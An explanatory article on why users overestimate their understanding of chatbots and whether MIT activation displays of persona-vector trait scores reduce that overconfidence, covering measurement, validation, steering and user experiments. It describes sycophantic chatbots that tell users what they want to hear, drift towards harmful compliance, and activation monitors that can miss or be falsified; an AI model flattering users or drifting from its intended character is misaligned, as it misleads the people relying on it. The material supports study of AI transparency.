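# Overconfidence in understanding a chatbot, and whether transparency displays reduce it

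## What it means to overestimate one's understanding of a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce a reply piece by piece. Whoever sets up a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, the instructions that set its character before the conversation starts. Users form expectations about how a chatbot will behave, such as whether it will be kind or will correct a mistake instead of agreeing with it. They are overconfident in their understanding of the chatbot when they take these expectations to be more reliable than they are.

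Designers have tried to help with transparency tools, meaning anything they show a user to reveal how an AI system works or will behave. One example is a written explanation of an answer. Another is an activation display, which shows readings from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Pat Pataranutaporn, whose group at the MIT Media Lab built two such displays, called the idea "something like a brain scan for AI" in MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work. He said that people who saw a display while designing a chatbot reported more trust in it, yet designed much the same chatbots as people who saw none. In a later experiment, he said, people with a display were less likely to become overconfident. So a user who looks at a chatbot's inner states may understand it better or may only feel that way, and will find it hard to tell which.

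### Feeling sure and being right

Perceived understanding is how well a person says they understand or can predict a chatbot, and researchers measure it by asking them. Tested understanding is how well the person's predictions match what the chatbot does, so measuring it requires the person to commit to predictions first. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) give an example in *Neural Transparency* of how the two can differ. Someone tells a chatbot to "be supportive", and the instruction makes it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear. The person who wrote the prompt may feel quite sure they know how the chatbot will behave, yet wrongly predict whether it will object to a reckless plan.

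Overconfidence is perceived understanding that exceeds tested understanding. When people attach a percentage to each prediction, it comes down to a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of predictions that are right

Suppose a user makes ten predictions about a chatbot with an average confidence of 80%, and six are right. The user is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The user then sees a transparency tool and makes ten more predictions. If confidence falls to 65% and six are still right, the overconfidence shrinks to 5 points. If confidence stays at 80% and eight are right, it disappears. The user understands the chatbot better only in the second case. The lower confidence in the first case is still useful because it may lead the user to double-check, but the user's predictions are wrong as often as before.

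Calibrated confidence matches how often one is right at each level of confidence, not just on average. Suppose someone is 100% sure of five predictions and gets three right, then 60% sure of five others and gets all five right. Their mean confidence and their accuracy are both 80%, so their average excess confidence is zero. They are still a poor judge of their own knowledge, since they did worst where they felt certain. A calibrated person would be right about 60% of the time when 60% sure and nearly always when certain.

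Ten predictions are also very few. Someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run will, by chance, score six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. And if each question has only two answers, such as whether the chatbot will be empathetic or unempathetic, guessing would get five right on average, so six is hardly a sign of knowledge. Researchers deal with luck by averaging over many people, and they can deal with guessing by asking for a degree ("how empathetic?") and measuring how far off each answer is. But accuracy then can't be subtracted from confidence, because an average error and a self-rating of, say, 5 on a seven-point scale are in different units. Both MIT experiments have this form. They can show confidence rising while accuracy stays the same, but they cannot show that someone was overconfident by 20 points.

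Understanding a chatbot also differs from reported trust, which is a user's own rating of how much they trust it, and from reliance, which is taking its advice or leaving its answers unchecked. A user who understands that a chatbot flatters everyone has little reason to trust it, while another may trust it with no idea how it will answer a hard question. Someone in a hurry may rate their trust low and follow the advice anyway because checking takes an hour. Higher trust ratings therefore do not show that a tool has improved users' understanding, and raising trust may do harm if the chatbot does not deserve it.

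### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists studied this kind of mistake well before chatbots were common. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one can explain how something works until one has to. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure used to study it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, with a causal chain connecting the steps. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

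The ratings fell, and a later calculation from two of the original studies put the drop at about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect by the usual conventions in psychology. People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts, and for the consequences of policy proposals as well as for household devices.

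The traditional explanation is that people have a rough theory of how a thing works and mistake it for a detailed one. Knowing that a car has a transmission and that it changes the gears feels like knowing the mechanism, until someone asks how the parts move. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* attributes part of the error to language. Someone who is trying to pair a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. On this account, people asked whether they understand a device may instead answer an easier question, whether they can use it.

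Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion most robust for things with visible mechanisms, where a person can work out an explanation on the spot. Someone holding a can opener can follow the wheel and the blade and feel they knew how it worked all along. Explanations also have no obvious end, which probably contributes to the illusion. A person trying to recall the capital of Peru finds out within seconds whether they know it, but can stop thinking about how a zipper works at any depth and feel finished.

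Other proposed causes are social. Gaviria and Corredor found in earlier work that the illusion was larger for topics people felt they ought to know about. In their 2024 experiment, with 255 students and events from national history, they found neither that effect nor a direct effect of keeping participants' minds busy with memory tasks while they made their first ratings. In an exploratory analysis, the illusion was larger among students who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller among those who reasoned more analytically. Knowledge does not always prevent the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works.

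It is less clear what the fall in ratings means. The procedure compares two self-ratings, so it measures a change in perceived understanding. Calling that change the exposure of an illusion assumes that the later rating is more accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) makes this assumption less safe, because it found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings for unrelated things. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* gave the example of people who fail to explain how snow forms and then doubt that they understand a zipper. Those people have become humbler in general without discovering a gap in what they know about zippers, and for some of them the new rating could even be too low.

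A chatbot user whose confidence drops after looking at an activation display may have learned where their predictions about the chatbot go wrong, or may simply have grown cautious after seeing something complicated. Only a test of their predictions can show which happened.

### Why chatbots may invite the illusion

Rozenblit and Keil's work on zippers applies only loosely to chatbots. They asked people to explain mechanisms, whereas a chatbot user mostly needs to predict behaviour, which people can do well without knowing the mechanism, as most drivers do with their cars. Few users would claim to know how a language model computes its next word, but many would claim to know what their chatbot is like. The risk is overconfidence about the chatbot's character, and there are reasons to think that talking with a chatbot encourages it.

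One reason people may overestimate their understanding of a chatbot is that its text is easy to read. People judge what they know partly by processing fluency, the feeling of ease that comes with a mental task. Gaviria and Corredor review evidence that people expect to remember less of material that feels hard to process. A chatbot's replies are usually smooth and on topic, so a reader who follows them easily may take this ease as a sign that they understand the chatbot itself. This is an inference from research on memory, which may not fully apply to understanding a chatbot.

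A chatbot's conversational manner can also lead users to overestimate how well they understand it. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why, and people already have one for anything that talks, based on other people. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, note that chatbot users often reason by metaphor or credit the program with human-like agency. A person who has been gentle for ten minutes will probably stay gentle, and a gentle tone usually goes with some concern for the listener. Neither rule necessarily holds for a language model. But a user who applies them will have an explanation for everything the chatbot does, which feels like understanding even when the explanation is wrong.

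Chatbots can also change during a conversation, because the model processes each new message together with what came before it. The conversation can gradually move a chatbot away from the character its system prompt describes, which Karny and Baez's group call drift. They point out that if the tone of the replies stays the same, users get no signal of the change. Mental models improve through feedback, which is poor here. A user's picture of the chatbot may be fair at the start and out of date twenty messages later, with nothing on the screen to lower their confidence in it. In a 246-person experiment by Karny and colleagues, participants' ratings of a chatbot's traits were further from the readings taken from its activations after ten minutes of conversation than before it.

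Overestimating one's understanding of a chatbot is easily confused with overestimating one's understanding of the topics it can explain, such as rainbows or tax law. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI, and that this feeling will spread as asking gets easier. A person could avoid this second mistake, and check every fact, while still being quite wrong about how the chatbot will respond when they are lonely or angry.

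### How overconfidence can defeat a transparency tool

Users who feel that they already understand a chatbot may see no reason to consult a transparency display, or may glance at it and go on judging the chatbot by its text. One participant in the 246-person experiment relied on the text in this way, saying they could tell from the replies whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. In other research, according to PsyPost, people who had just run into gaps in their own knowledge became more receptive to expert opinion. The experts in that research were economists, and people may not defer to a coloured chart in the same way. If the finding does carry over, overconfident users will be the least inclined to look at a display, even though they need it most.

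The other danger is that a transparency display can itself make users feel that they understand the chatbot. *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes* describes experiments in which people rated their knowledge of processes such as how rainbows form. Those who saw a related photo, such as one of a rainbow, believed that they knew more, although the photo showed nothing about how the process works. The researchers suspect that a photo brings relevant thoughts and images to mind more easily, and that people mistake this ease for knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because an activation display does carry information. But a user can feel more knowledgeable after seeing the display without taking in that information, and a chart that seems to show the inside of the chatbot might increase perceived knowledge more than a photo of a rainbow does.

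These two failures would produce different data and need different fixes. If users ignore a display, their confidence and accuracy should both be about the same as without it, and the designer needs to reduce that confidence before the display appears. If the display strengthens users' feeling of understanding, their confidence rises but their accuracy does not, and making the display more prominent would make matters worse. A designer cannot tell which problem they have from an experiment that records only trust and satisfaction.

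Findings so far support three views of how transparency tools affect overconfidence. The first is that activation displays limit it, because users who see how a chatbot's readings differ from their expectations stop growing more confident, as the 246-person experiment suggests. The second is that transparency raises trust and confidence more than it raises understanding. This fits the 80-person experiment, in which people with a display trusted their chatbots more but felt no better able to predict them. The third is that people see the limits of their understanding only when something tests it, such as a failed prediction or an explanation they cannot finish.

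## How a chatbot's internal activations become a display of traits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the 246-person experiment, each list has 4,096 numbers. A trait such as kindness or flattery corresponds to a pattern across the whole list rather than to any single number, so displaying the trait requires finding that pattern first.

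*Persona vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others, treats a character trait as a direction in the space of activations. Karny and colleagues used its method to find these directions in Llama-3.2-3B for the 80-person experiment and later in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and run them. Outsiders cannot read the activations of a model kept on its owner's private servers.

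### From contrasting prompts to a trait vector

Karny and colleagues first had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write five pairs of system prompts for each trait, with the two prompts in each pair asking for opposite behaviour. For empathy, one prompt told Llama to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, and the other told it to keep to the facts and dismiss the person's emotions. For each trait, Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring it out, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, which gave 400 replies per trait.

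A prompt that asks for coldness does not always produce a cold reply, so another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept replies to the trait prompts that scored above 50 and replies to the opposing prompts that scored below 50. This step is hardest for unpleasant traits, because Llama often refuses to be toxic. In the 246-person study, Karny and colleagues found that their first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly, partly because refusals left too few examples and GPT-4.1-mini misclassified replies. They got usable vectors after collecting five replies for each combination of prompt and question and switching to the stronger GPT-4.1 as judge.

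For each reply they kept, they averaged the activations over all its tokens at each layer. They then averaged across the replies that showed the trait and, separately, across those that showed its opposite, and subtracted the second average from the first to get the trait vector. This cancels out what the two groups have in common, such as being English text about a friend's job, but keeps any systematic difference, whether or not it is empathy. If the caring replies also tend to be longer, the vector will point partly towards length.

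### From a trait vector to a trait score

A trait score measures how far the model's current activations lie along the trait vector. (The 80-person study calls it a persona score and the 246-person study a behavioral score.) The calculation is a projection, which works like the shadow that one arrow casts on the line of another. If **a** is the current activation and **v** the trait vector, the formula in the 80-person study is

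score = **a**·**v** / ‖**v**‖

and the formula in the 246-person study is

score = **a**·**v** / ‖**v**‖²

Here **a**·**v** is the dot product, which you get by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖**v**‖ is the length of **v**. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If **a** = (6, 2) and **v** = (3, 4), the dot product is 6×3 + 2×4 = 26, and the length of **v** is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The first formula gives the length of the shadow, 26/5 = 5.2. The second gives 26/25 = 1.04, so the shadow is 1.04 times as long as **v**.

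The difference matters because some trait vectors are longer than others. If **v** were twice as long, (6, 8), the first formula would still give 5.2, but the second would give 0.52, because it measures the shadow relative to the gap between the trait replies and the opposite replies. It is not entirely clear which formula the software in the 80-person study used, since Karny and colleagues mention normalising the score by the vector's length after already dividing by it.

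The two studies also took **a** from different tokens. The 80-person study used the last token of the system prompt, so the score described the chatbot before any conversation. The 246-person study used the last token of the user's latest message. By then the model had processed the whole conversation so far but had not begun its reply, so the score was a forecast of that reply.

Raw scores still cannot be compared on one chart, because the traits have different ranges. A raw score of 0.5 could be near the maximum for empathy but modest for toxicity. The researchers therefore used prompts written to push each trait to its extremes and recorded the highest and lowest scores. They divided positive scores by the highest and negative scores by the lowest, so that every trait runs from 0 to 1 in each direction. If the highest raw score is 1.3 for empathy and 2.6 for toxicity, a raw score of 1.04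 becomes 0.8 for empathy and 0.4 for toxicity.

Rescaling does not move zero, so zero may not fall halfway between the average scores of the trait replies and the opposite replies. This is a weakness because the display labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative scores "unempathetic". The second formula always puts the two averages exactly 1 apart, but they could be 0.5 and −0.5 or 1.4 and 0.4. With averages of 1.4 and 0.4, the display would label a typical unempathetic reply "empathetic".

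Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, built an empathy direction for a small model in a similar way. Its scores for 12 replies correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.71), but all 12 scores were negative, even those of the most empathetic replies. Cadile suspected that the direction measured a lack of focus on the task more than empathy. A display that splits scores at zero would have labelled all 12 replies unempathetic.

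### What the user sees

Karny and colleagues call their chart a sunburst. Its inner ring has a green sector for traits they consider desirable, a red one for potentially harmful traits and a grey one for neutral traits. A wedge for each trait extends outwards from the ring, and a higher score makes a longer wedge. Every trait has two labels at mirrored positions, so an empathy score of −0.3 appears as a wedge of 0.3 for "unempathetic" and none for "empathetic". The researchers chose a circle over a list because people tend to favour items at the top of a list, and because the jagged outline gives each chatbot a shape that users can take in at a glance.

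Pointing at a wedge brings up a short description of the trait, its opposite and a percentage. "80% empathetic" means that the score is 80% of the highest one the researchers obtained with their extreme prompts, but a user could easily take it to mean that four replies in five will be empathetic. The colours add a judgement that does not come from the activations. "Romantic", for instance, is in the red sector, although some people want a romantic chatbot.

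In the 80-person experiment, the chart had 16 labels for eight traits, including humour, formality and hallucination, the tendency to state invented things as fact. Participants pressed a button to see the chart for the system prompt they had written, and had to generate a new chart whenever they changed the prompt. The 246-person experiment used 12 labels for six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. One group saw a chart that stayed fixed throughout the conversation, and another saw one that changed after every message.

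The group with the changing chart also had a panel below the chart that tracked one trait through the conversation. Each turn appeared as a dot between the trait's two poles, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", with new dots added at the bottom of the line. Clicking a wedge of the chart switched the panel to that trait. Clicking a dot restored the chart from that turn and scrolled the chat to the message before the change, so users could look for the cause.

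Because many parts of the display change at once, the interface also highlights the largest change. After each turn, a line such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" under the user's message names the trait whose score moved most, and the matching wedge, dot and message pulse lightly. Karny and colleagues mention no minimum size for a swing. If there is none, a cue appears even after a trivial change, and users may learn to ignore it. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the cues compare only neighbouring turns. A chatbot that grows slightly more sycophantic with every message might never trigger a sycophancy cue, even though the panel is meant to reveal this gradual drift.

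### What the researchers checked

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues asked Claude to write new system prompts expressing a trait at a given level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. They then fitted a straight line between the requested levels and the trait scores, and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| | 80-person experiment | 246-person experiment |
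|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Test prompts per trait | 25, at five levels | 100, at ten levels |
| Fit (R²) | 0.73–0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity; 0.56–0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement; 0.34 for hallucination | At least 0.90 for all six traits |

Karny and colleagues attribute the poor result for hallucination to the difficulty of making a model invent facts consistently, whereas a model can be cold on request. The later figures are much better, and the fit for sycophancy rose from moderate to very good. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because the researchers changed the model, the formula, the judge and the number of test prompts, and dropped hallucination.

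The researchers also chose to read the layer of the model with the best average fit. This slightly inflates the reported figures, because they used the same test prompts to choose the layer and to measure the fit. Claude wrote both the prompts that produced the vectors and the prompts that tested them. A vector that partly reflected Claude's way of describing empathy would do well on such a test and less well on prompts that ordinary people write. The 80-person study gives some reason to worry about wording, because shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

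Scores can also fit the requested levels well over the whole range but poorly within part of it. Suppose scores follow ten evenly used levels with an R² of 0.90, and most emotional-support chatbots fall at levels 7, 8 and 9, as they might. Among prompts at those three levels, with the same amount of scatter, the requested level would account for only about 42% of the variation in scores. A display could therefore reliably distinguish a kind chatbot from a cruel one but be unreliable for judging which of two kind chatbots is kinder.

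For the 246-person study, three people (one author and two other researchers) rated 60 of the 600 test prompts without relying on Claude's labels. Their ratings differed from the requested levels by an average of 0.99 points on the ten-point scale, so Claude had written prompts of roughly the intended strength. But the raters read only system prompts, not replies. Together, the two checks show that trait scores rise and fall with the intensity specified in the system prompt. They don't show whether the scores also follow how a chatbot's replies come across in free conversation, which is what a user wants to know.

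Karny and colleagues came closer to that question with simulated conversations, in which they sent the chatbot messages designed to bring out each trait. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages meant to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The chatbot may not have flattered, or it may have flattered without raising the score. The researchers compared scores before and after each message but did not rate the replies, so the result fits both explanations. In a conversation with a real participant, the chatbot had a negative empathy score on every turn, although the researchers note that its replies read as supportive on the surface. They interpret this as a case where the model's true state was not visible in its text, but a badly placed zero point on the empathy scale would produce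 the same pattern.

### Whether trait scores predict behaviour

Adding a trait vector to a model's activations, a technique called steering, can change what the model does, which is the main reason to take these vectors seriously. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering with a carelessness vector raised a judge model's rating of how careless the replies were from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for the small model Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model divide $100 with another player. It gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. They also compared altruism scores with a judge's ratings of the replies, a check that the MIT studies lack, and found that the two rose together when prompts encouraged altruism.

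Steering works better for some traits than for others. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied empathy in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The activations clearly separated conversations with high and low empathy. But adding a direction for emotional warmth to Llama's activations raised the measured warmth of its replies by only about 8% of the natural difference between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, similarly found that directions for broad personality traits such as extraversion were good at detecting a trait but had limited influence on open-ended text.

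A display can still be accurate when steering along a trait's direction barely changes the chatbot's replies. But weak steering weakens one argument for using activations. Karny and colleagues chose activations over a program that rates the chatbot's text because they wanted to show the mechanisms responsible for a reply. A direction that barely changes the replies may be only a by-product of those mechanisms.

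One likely cause of unreliable steering is that a single straight line describes some behaviours badly. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples all pointed in roughly the same direction. Designers could check for this before adding a trait to a chart. They may be unable to chart some traits, since *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard procedure yields no usable vector.

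Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether a reading predicts later behaviour, reported in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three large open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the activations of the model's ordinary helpful character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This drift supports the MIT group's case for updating a display as people talk.

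Lu and colleagues then gave models a role, measured their position on the axis, and followed up with a harmful request. Models further from the assistant end complied more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, which means that position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies. Position can therefore signal a higher risk, but it is not enough to judge a particular chatbot. For example, the angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant end, yet models playing the demon give more harmful replies. The axis seems to be partly causal, because limiting how far activations could move along it cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

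These results only partly carry over to the MIT displays. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the model's whole reply. The MIT group built its vectors this way too, but took its readings at the end of the user's message, before the model replied. Jisun found that a direction built from replies was nearly perpendicular to one built from the moment before a reply, with a cosine between 0.13 and 0.20 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Jisun's example conversations differed from the MIT prompts, and the good fit in the MIT checks shows that readings taken before the reply carry information, though it may not be quite the information the vectors were built to capture.

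A reading taken there may, for instance, reflect what someone has just asked of the chatbot instead of what it is about to do. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested lie detectors that work on activations. When replies that stated nothing were inserted, there was no difference in lying to detect, yet the detectors still distinguished between the instructions the model had received. The MIT checks compared scores with instructions, so they cannot rule this out. Sycophancy is a particular concern because, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a sycophancy direction built by Chen's method distinguished strong pushback against the user from none only slightly better than chance (0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

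### One label for several behaviours

Psychologists usually distinguish understanding what someone feels from sharing the feeling, but a wedge labelled "empathetic" suggests that empathy is one quantity. Jisun found that the directions for the two kinds were nearly perpendicular in Llama, and *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) also treats empathy as several mechanisms. A chatbot that describes a user's grief precisely but without warmth could therefore get a high or a low score, depending on which kind of empathy dominated the replies used to compute the vector.

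The opposite labels may not be two ends of one scale either. Sun and Zhang found that altruism scores were much the same whether they told the model to be selfish or gave it no instruction. Steering strongly away from altruism sometimes even made the model more generous. They suggest that selfishness may have a direction of its own. On the MIT chart, the opposite of "sycophantic" is "honest", but a chatbot can contradict a user and still be wrong or deceptive, so a long "honest" wedge is better read as "unlikely to flatter".

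A model's actions can also differ from its words. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards forgiveness, a judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. It talked about rebuilding trust while sending the other player less money. This may matter little for companion chatbots, which mostly talk, but it would matter more for a chatbot that spends money or sends messages on someone's behalf.

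### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

The MIT group built its vectors from single questions and answers but applied them to ten-minute conversations. This assumes that a direction means the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Then they fed the model a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. By the end, the activations for false answers about that topic fell on the "true" side, while those for answers about basic science stayed where they were.

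The change seems to come from playing a role. When the conversation was an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. They moved much less after the model had only written a science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a fixed interpretation of a direction can therefore mislead. The warning applies most directly to role-play chatbots, and one of the two system prompts in the 246-person experiment invited role-play.

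Still, they studied directions for truth and ethics, not for empathy or sycophancy, and chose rather extreme conversations. The effect was also weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1-8B is between those sizes, so it might be only mildly affected. A display for today's much larger chatbots would run a greater risk. Its designers also could not rely on the MIT vectors, which apply only to the model they came from. Cadile found that even for the same 12 replies, empathy directions from two other models gave scores almost unrelated to the human ratings.

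### Falsified displays

A faulty display can do more harm than no display, because a user who sees a falsely low toxicity reading may become less cautious. Karny and colleagues warn that someone could also falsify a reading. For example, a chatbot provider might show less sycophancy than it measured, leading users to take flattering answers as factual. Users could not discover this by themselves, because checking a reading requires the model's activations, the trait vector and the limits used for rescaling, and for most commercial chatbots only the provider has the activations.

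A provider could mislead users even with correctly calculated numbers. It could leave out an unflattering trait, colour it grey instead of red, or use a more extreme prompt to set the top of the scale. For example, a raw sycophancy score of 1.04 fills 80% of the wedge if the highest score is 1.3, but only 20% if a more extreme prompt raises the highest score to 5.2.

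## The view that displays temper overconfidence

The best evidence that activation displays limit overconfidence is the 246-person experiment in which Karny and colleagues measured how accurately people judged a chatbot's traits and how well they thought they could predict its behaviour. Participants with a display judged the traits somewhat more accurately than those without one. Only the participants without a display became more confident.

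### How the experiment worked

Karny and colleagues recruited adults in the United States, aged 18 to 76, through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants completed two sessions in one sitting, typically in about 35 minutes, and used a different chatbot in each. One was a formal, compliant assistant instructed to obey the user, and the other was a bold, independent character willing to play any role. Some participants started with the assistant and others with the role-play character, so the order could not make either seem harder to judge.

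Each session began with the chatbot's system prompt, which was blurred so that participants had to click on each sentence in turn to read it. This made the text hard to skim. Participants then predicted how the chatbot would behave by rating it on six traits from −10 to +10, for example from sycophantic to honest. After chatting with it for ten minutes about whatever they liked, they rated it on the same traits again, based on what they had seen.

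Nobody had a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly gave 85 people a fixed chart of the trait scores for the system prompt and 80 people a chart that changed after every message. Both groups could look at their chart during the chat and while making their predictions. The other 81 people got only a list of the six traits with definitions, so they knew just as well which traits to look for.

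This comparison group makes the design fairly strong, because practice at rating traits, or boredom by the second session, should affect all three groups. In the first session, the researchers also measured how well each person judged a chatbot unaided. The groups started out about equally accurate, and the main results held when the researchers adjusted for individual differences.

In surveys at the start and end of the study, participants rated on seven-point scales how well they could predict a chatbot's behaviour, how well they could predict its negative behaviour in particular, and how much they trusted it.

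### How far off people's ratings were

The researchers divided each rating by 10, so that it ran from −1 to 1 like the trait scores. For each participant and session they then calculated a rating error, which they call calibration error:

rating error = √( [(r₁ − s₁)² + (r₂ − s₂)² + … + (r₆ − s₆)²] / 6 )

Here r is the participant's rating of a trait and s is the chatbot's score for it. Suppose a participant is off by 0.3 on five traits and by 1.5 on the sixth, perhaps because they expected a flatterer and the score leans strongly towards honesty. The squared gaps are 0.09 for each of the first five traits and 2.25 for the sixth. Their average is 0.45, and its square root is 0.67. This is higher than the average gap of 0.5 because squaring gives the large mistake extra weight.

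Because the scores change as people chat, the researchers compared ratings with the scores at the start, at the last turn and averaged over the conversation. They consider the average the best match for ratings given after chatting, since participants were judging the whole conversation. In the first session, when nobody had a display, the errors were as follows.

| | Assistant | Role-play character |
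|---|---|---|
| Predictions before the chat, against initial scores | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Ratings after the chat, against initial scores | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ratings after the chat, against average scores | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Ratings after the chat, against final scores | 0.70 | 0.73 |

An error of 0.6 to 0.7 means that people typically missed the trait scores by 6 or 7 points on the scale from −10 to +10, which is about as bad as guessing. Marking the scale at random would give an error of about 0.58 if every trait score were zero, and a larger one if the scores were further from zero. Some of the error may come from how people use rating scales, though. A participant might mark 8 for "clearly empathetic" where the software's score is equivalent to 4, even though both scores indicate that the chatbot is empathetic.

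### Why talking to a chatbot might worsen one's picture of it

People's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Changes in the chatbot cannot fully explain this, because the error rose even when both sets of ratings were compared with the same initial scores. It went from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character. The error also rose when the later ratings were compared with the average scores, which allow for changes during the chat.

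Extra information can mislead people when it is vivid and easy to have opinions about. In the experiments reported in *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw statistics such as the halftime score, and half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made people's predictions less accurate and their confidence higher. A chat may have a similar effect. Participants had just read the system prompt sentence by sentence, and a lively conversation could distract them from what they had read. A conversation also shows only a narrow sample of what the chatbot can do, because someone who spends ten minutes asking for recipes sees little of how it handles romance or insults.

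Conversation also gives people few chances to find out that they are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, several conversations with the unreliable chatbot did not put people off its advice. They followed it 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

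Jones and colleagues studied whether people take advice on factual questions, which differs from judging a chatbot's character. But the MIT participants without a display were in much the same position as the people who got no feedback. They rated the traits, chatted and rated them again, and never learned which ratings were inaccurate.

Karny and colleagues also think participants judged the role-play character less accurately than the assistant partly because it was more changeable. In their simulated conversations, a message moved the scores by an average of 0.25 for the role-play character and 0.23 for the assistant. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .025), but it is so small that it probably explains little of the gap in accuracy.

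The rise in error may also come from how the experiment measured error. After the chat, people judged the chatbot by its text. Replies that seem supportive can come with a low empathy score, so reading them closely may move a person's judgment further from the score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers, Karny and others, describes a similar mismatch called the calibration gap, the difference between a model's internal confidence in an answer and the confidence that people perceive. The rise in error supports the first view only to the extent that the scores are the right standard.

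### What the displays changed

In the second session, people with either kind of chart had smaller errors than people with none in all four comparisons. The table gives each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A negative *d* means less error with a chart.

| Display against no display | *d* | p |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions before the chat, against initial scores | −0.49 | < .001 |
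| Ratings after the chat, against initial scores | −0.34 | .013 |
| Ratings after the chat, against final scores | −0.35 | .009 |
| Ratings after the chat, against average scores | −0.36 | .008 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if displays had no effect. For the last row, it is about 1 in 125, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The displays' effect in the MIT experiment, a *d* of 0.36, was ordinary by the standards of social psychology. Lovakov and Agadullina (2021), in *Empirically derived guidelines for effect size interpretation in social psychology*, collected published results and found a median *d* of 0.36, with a quarter of the effects below 0.15 and a quarter above 0.65. These figures are lower than the statistician Jacob Cohen's usual benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, which the online guide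 *Benchmarks* lists.

If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the display had no effect. Results from the first session imply that individual errors typically lay within about 0.17 of the average, so a *d* of −0.36 is a drop of roughly 0.06, or a little over half a point on the scale from −10 to +10. That would about cancel the extra error that came with chatting, but the typical user would still be some 6 points off.

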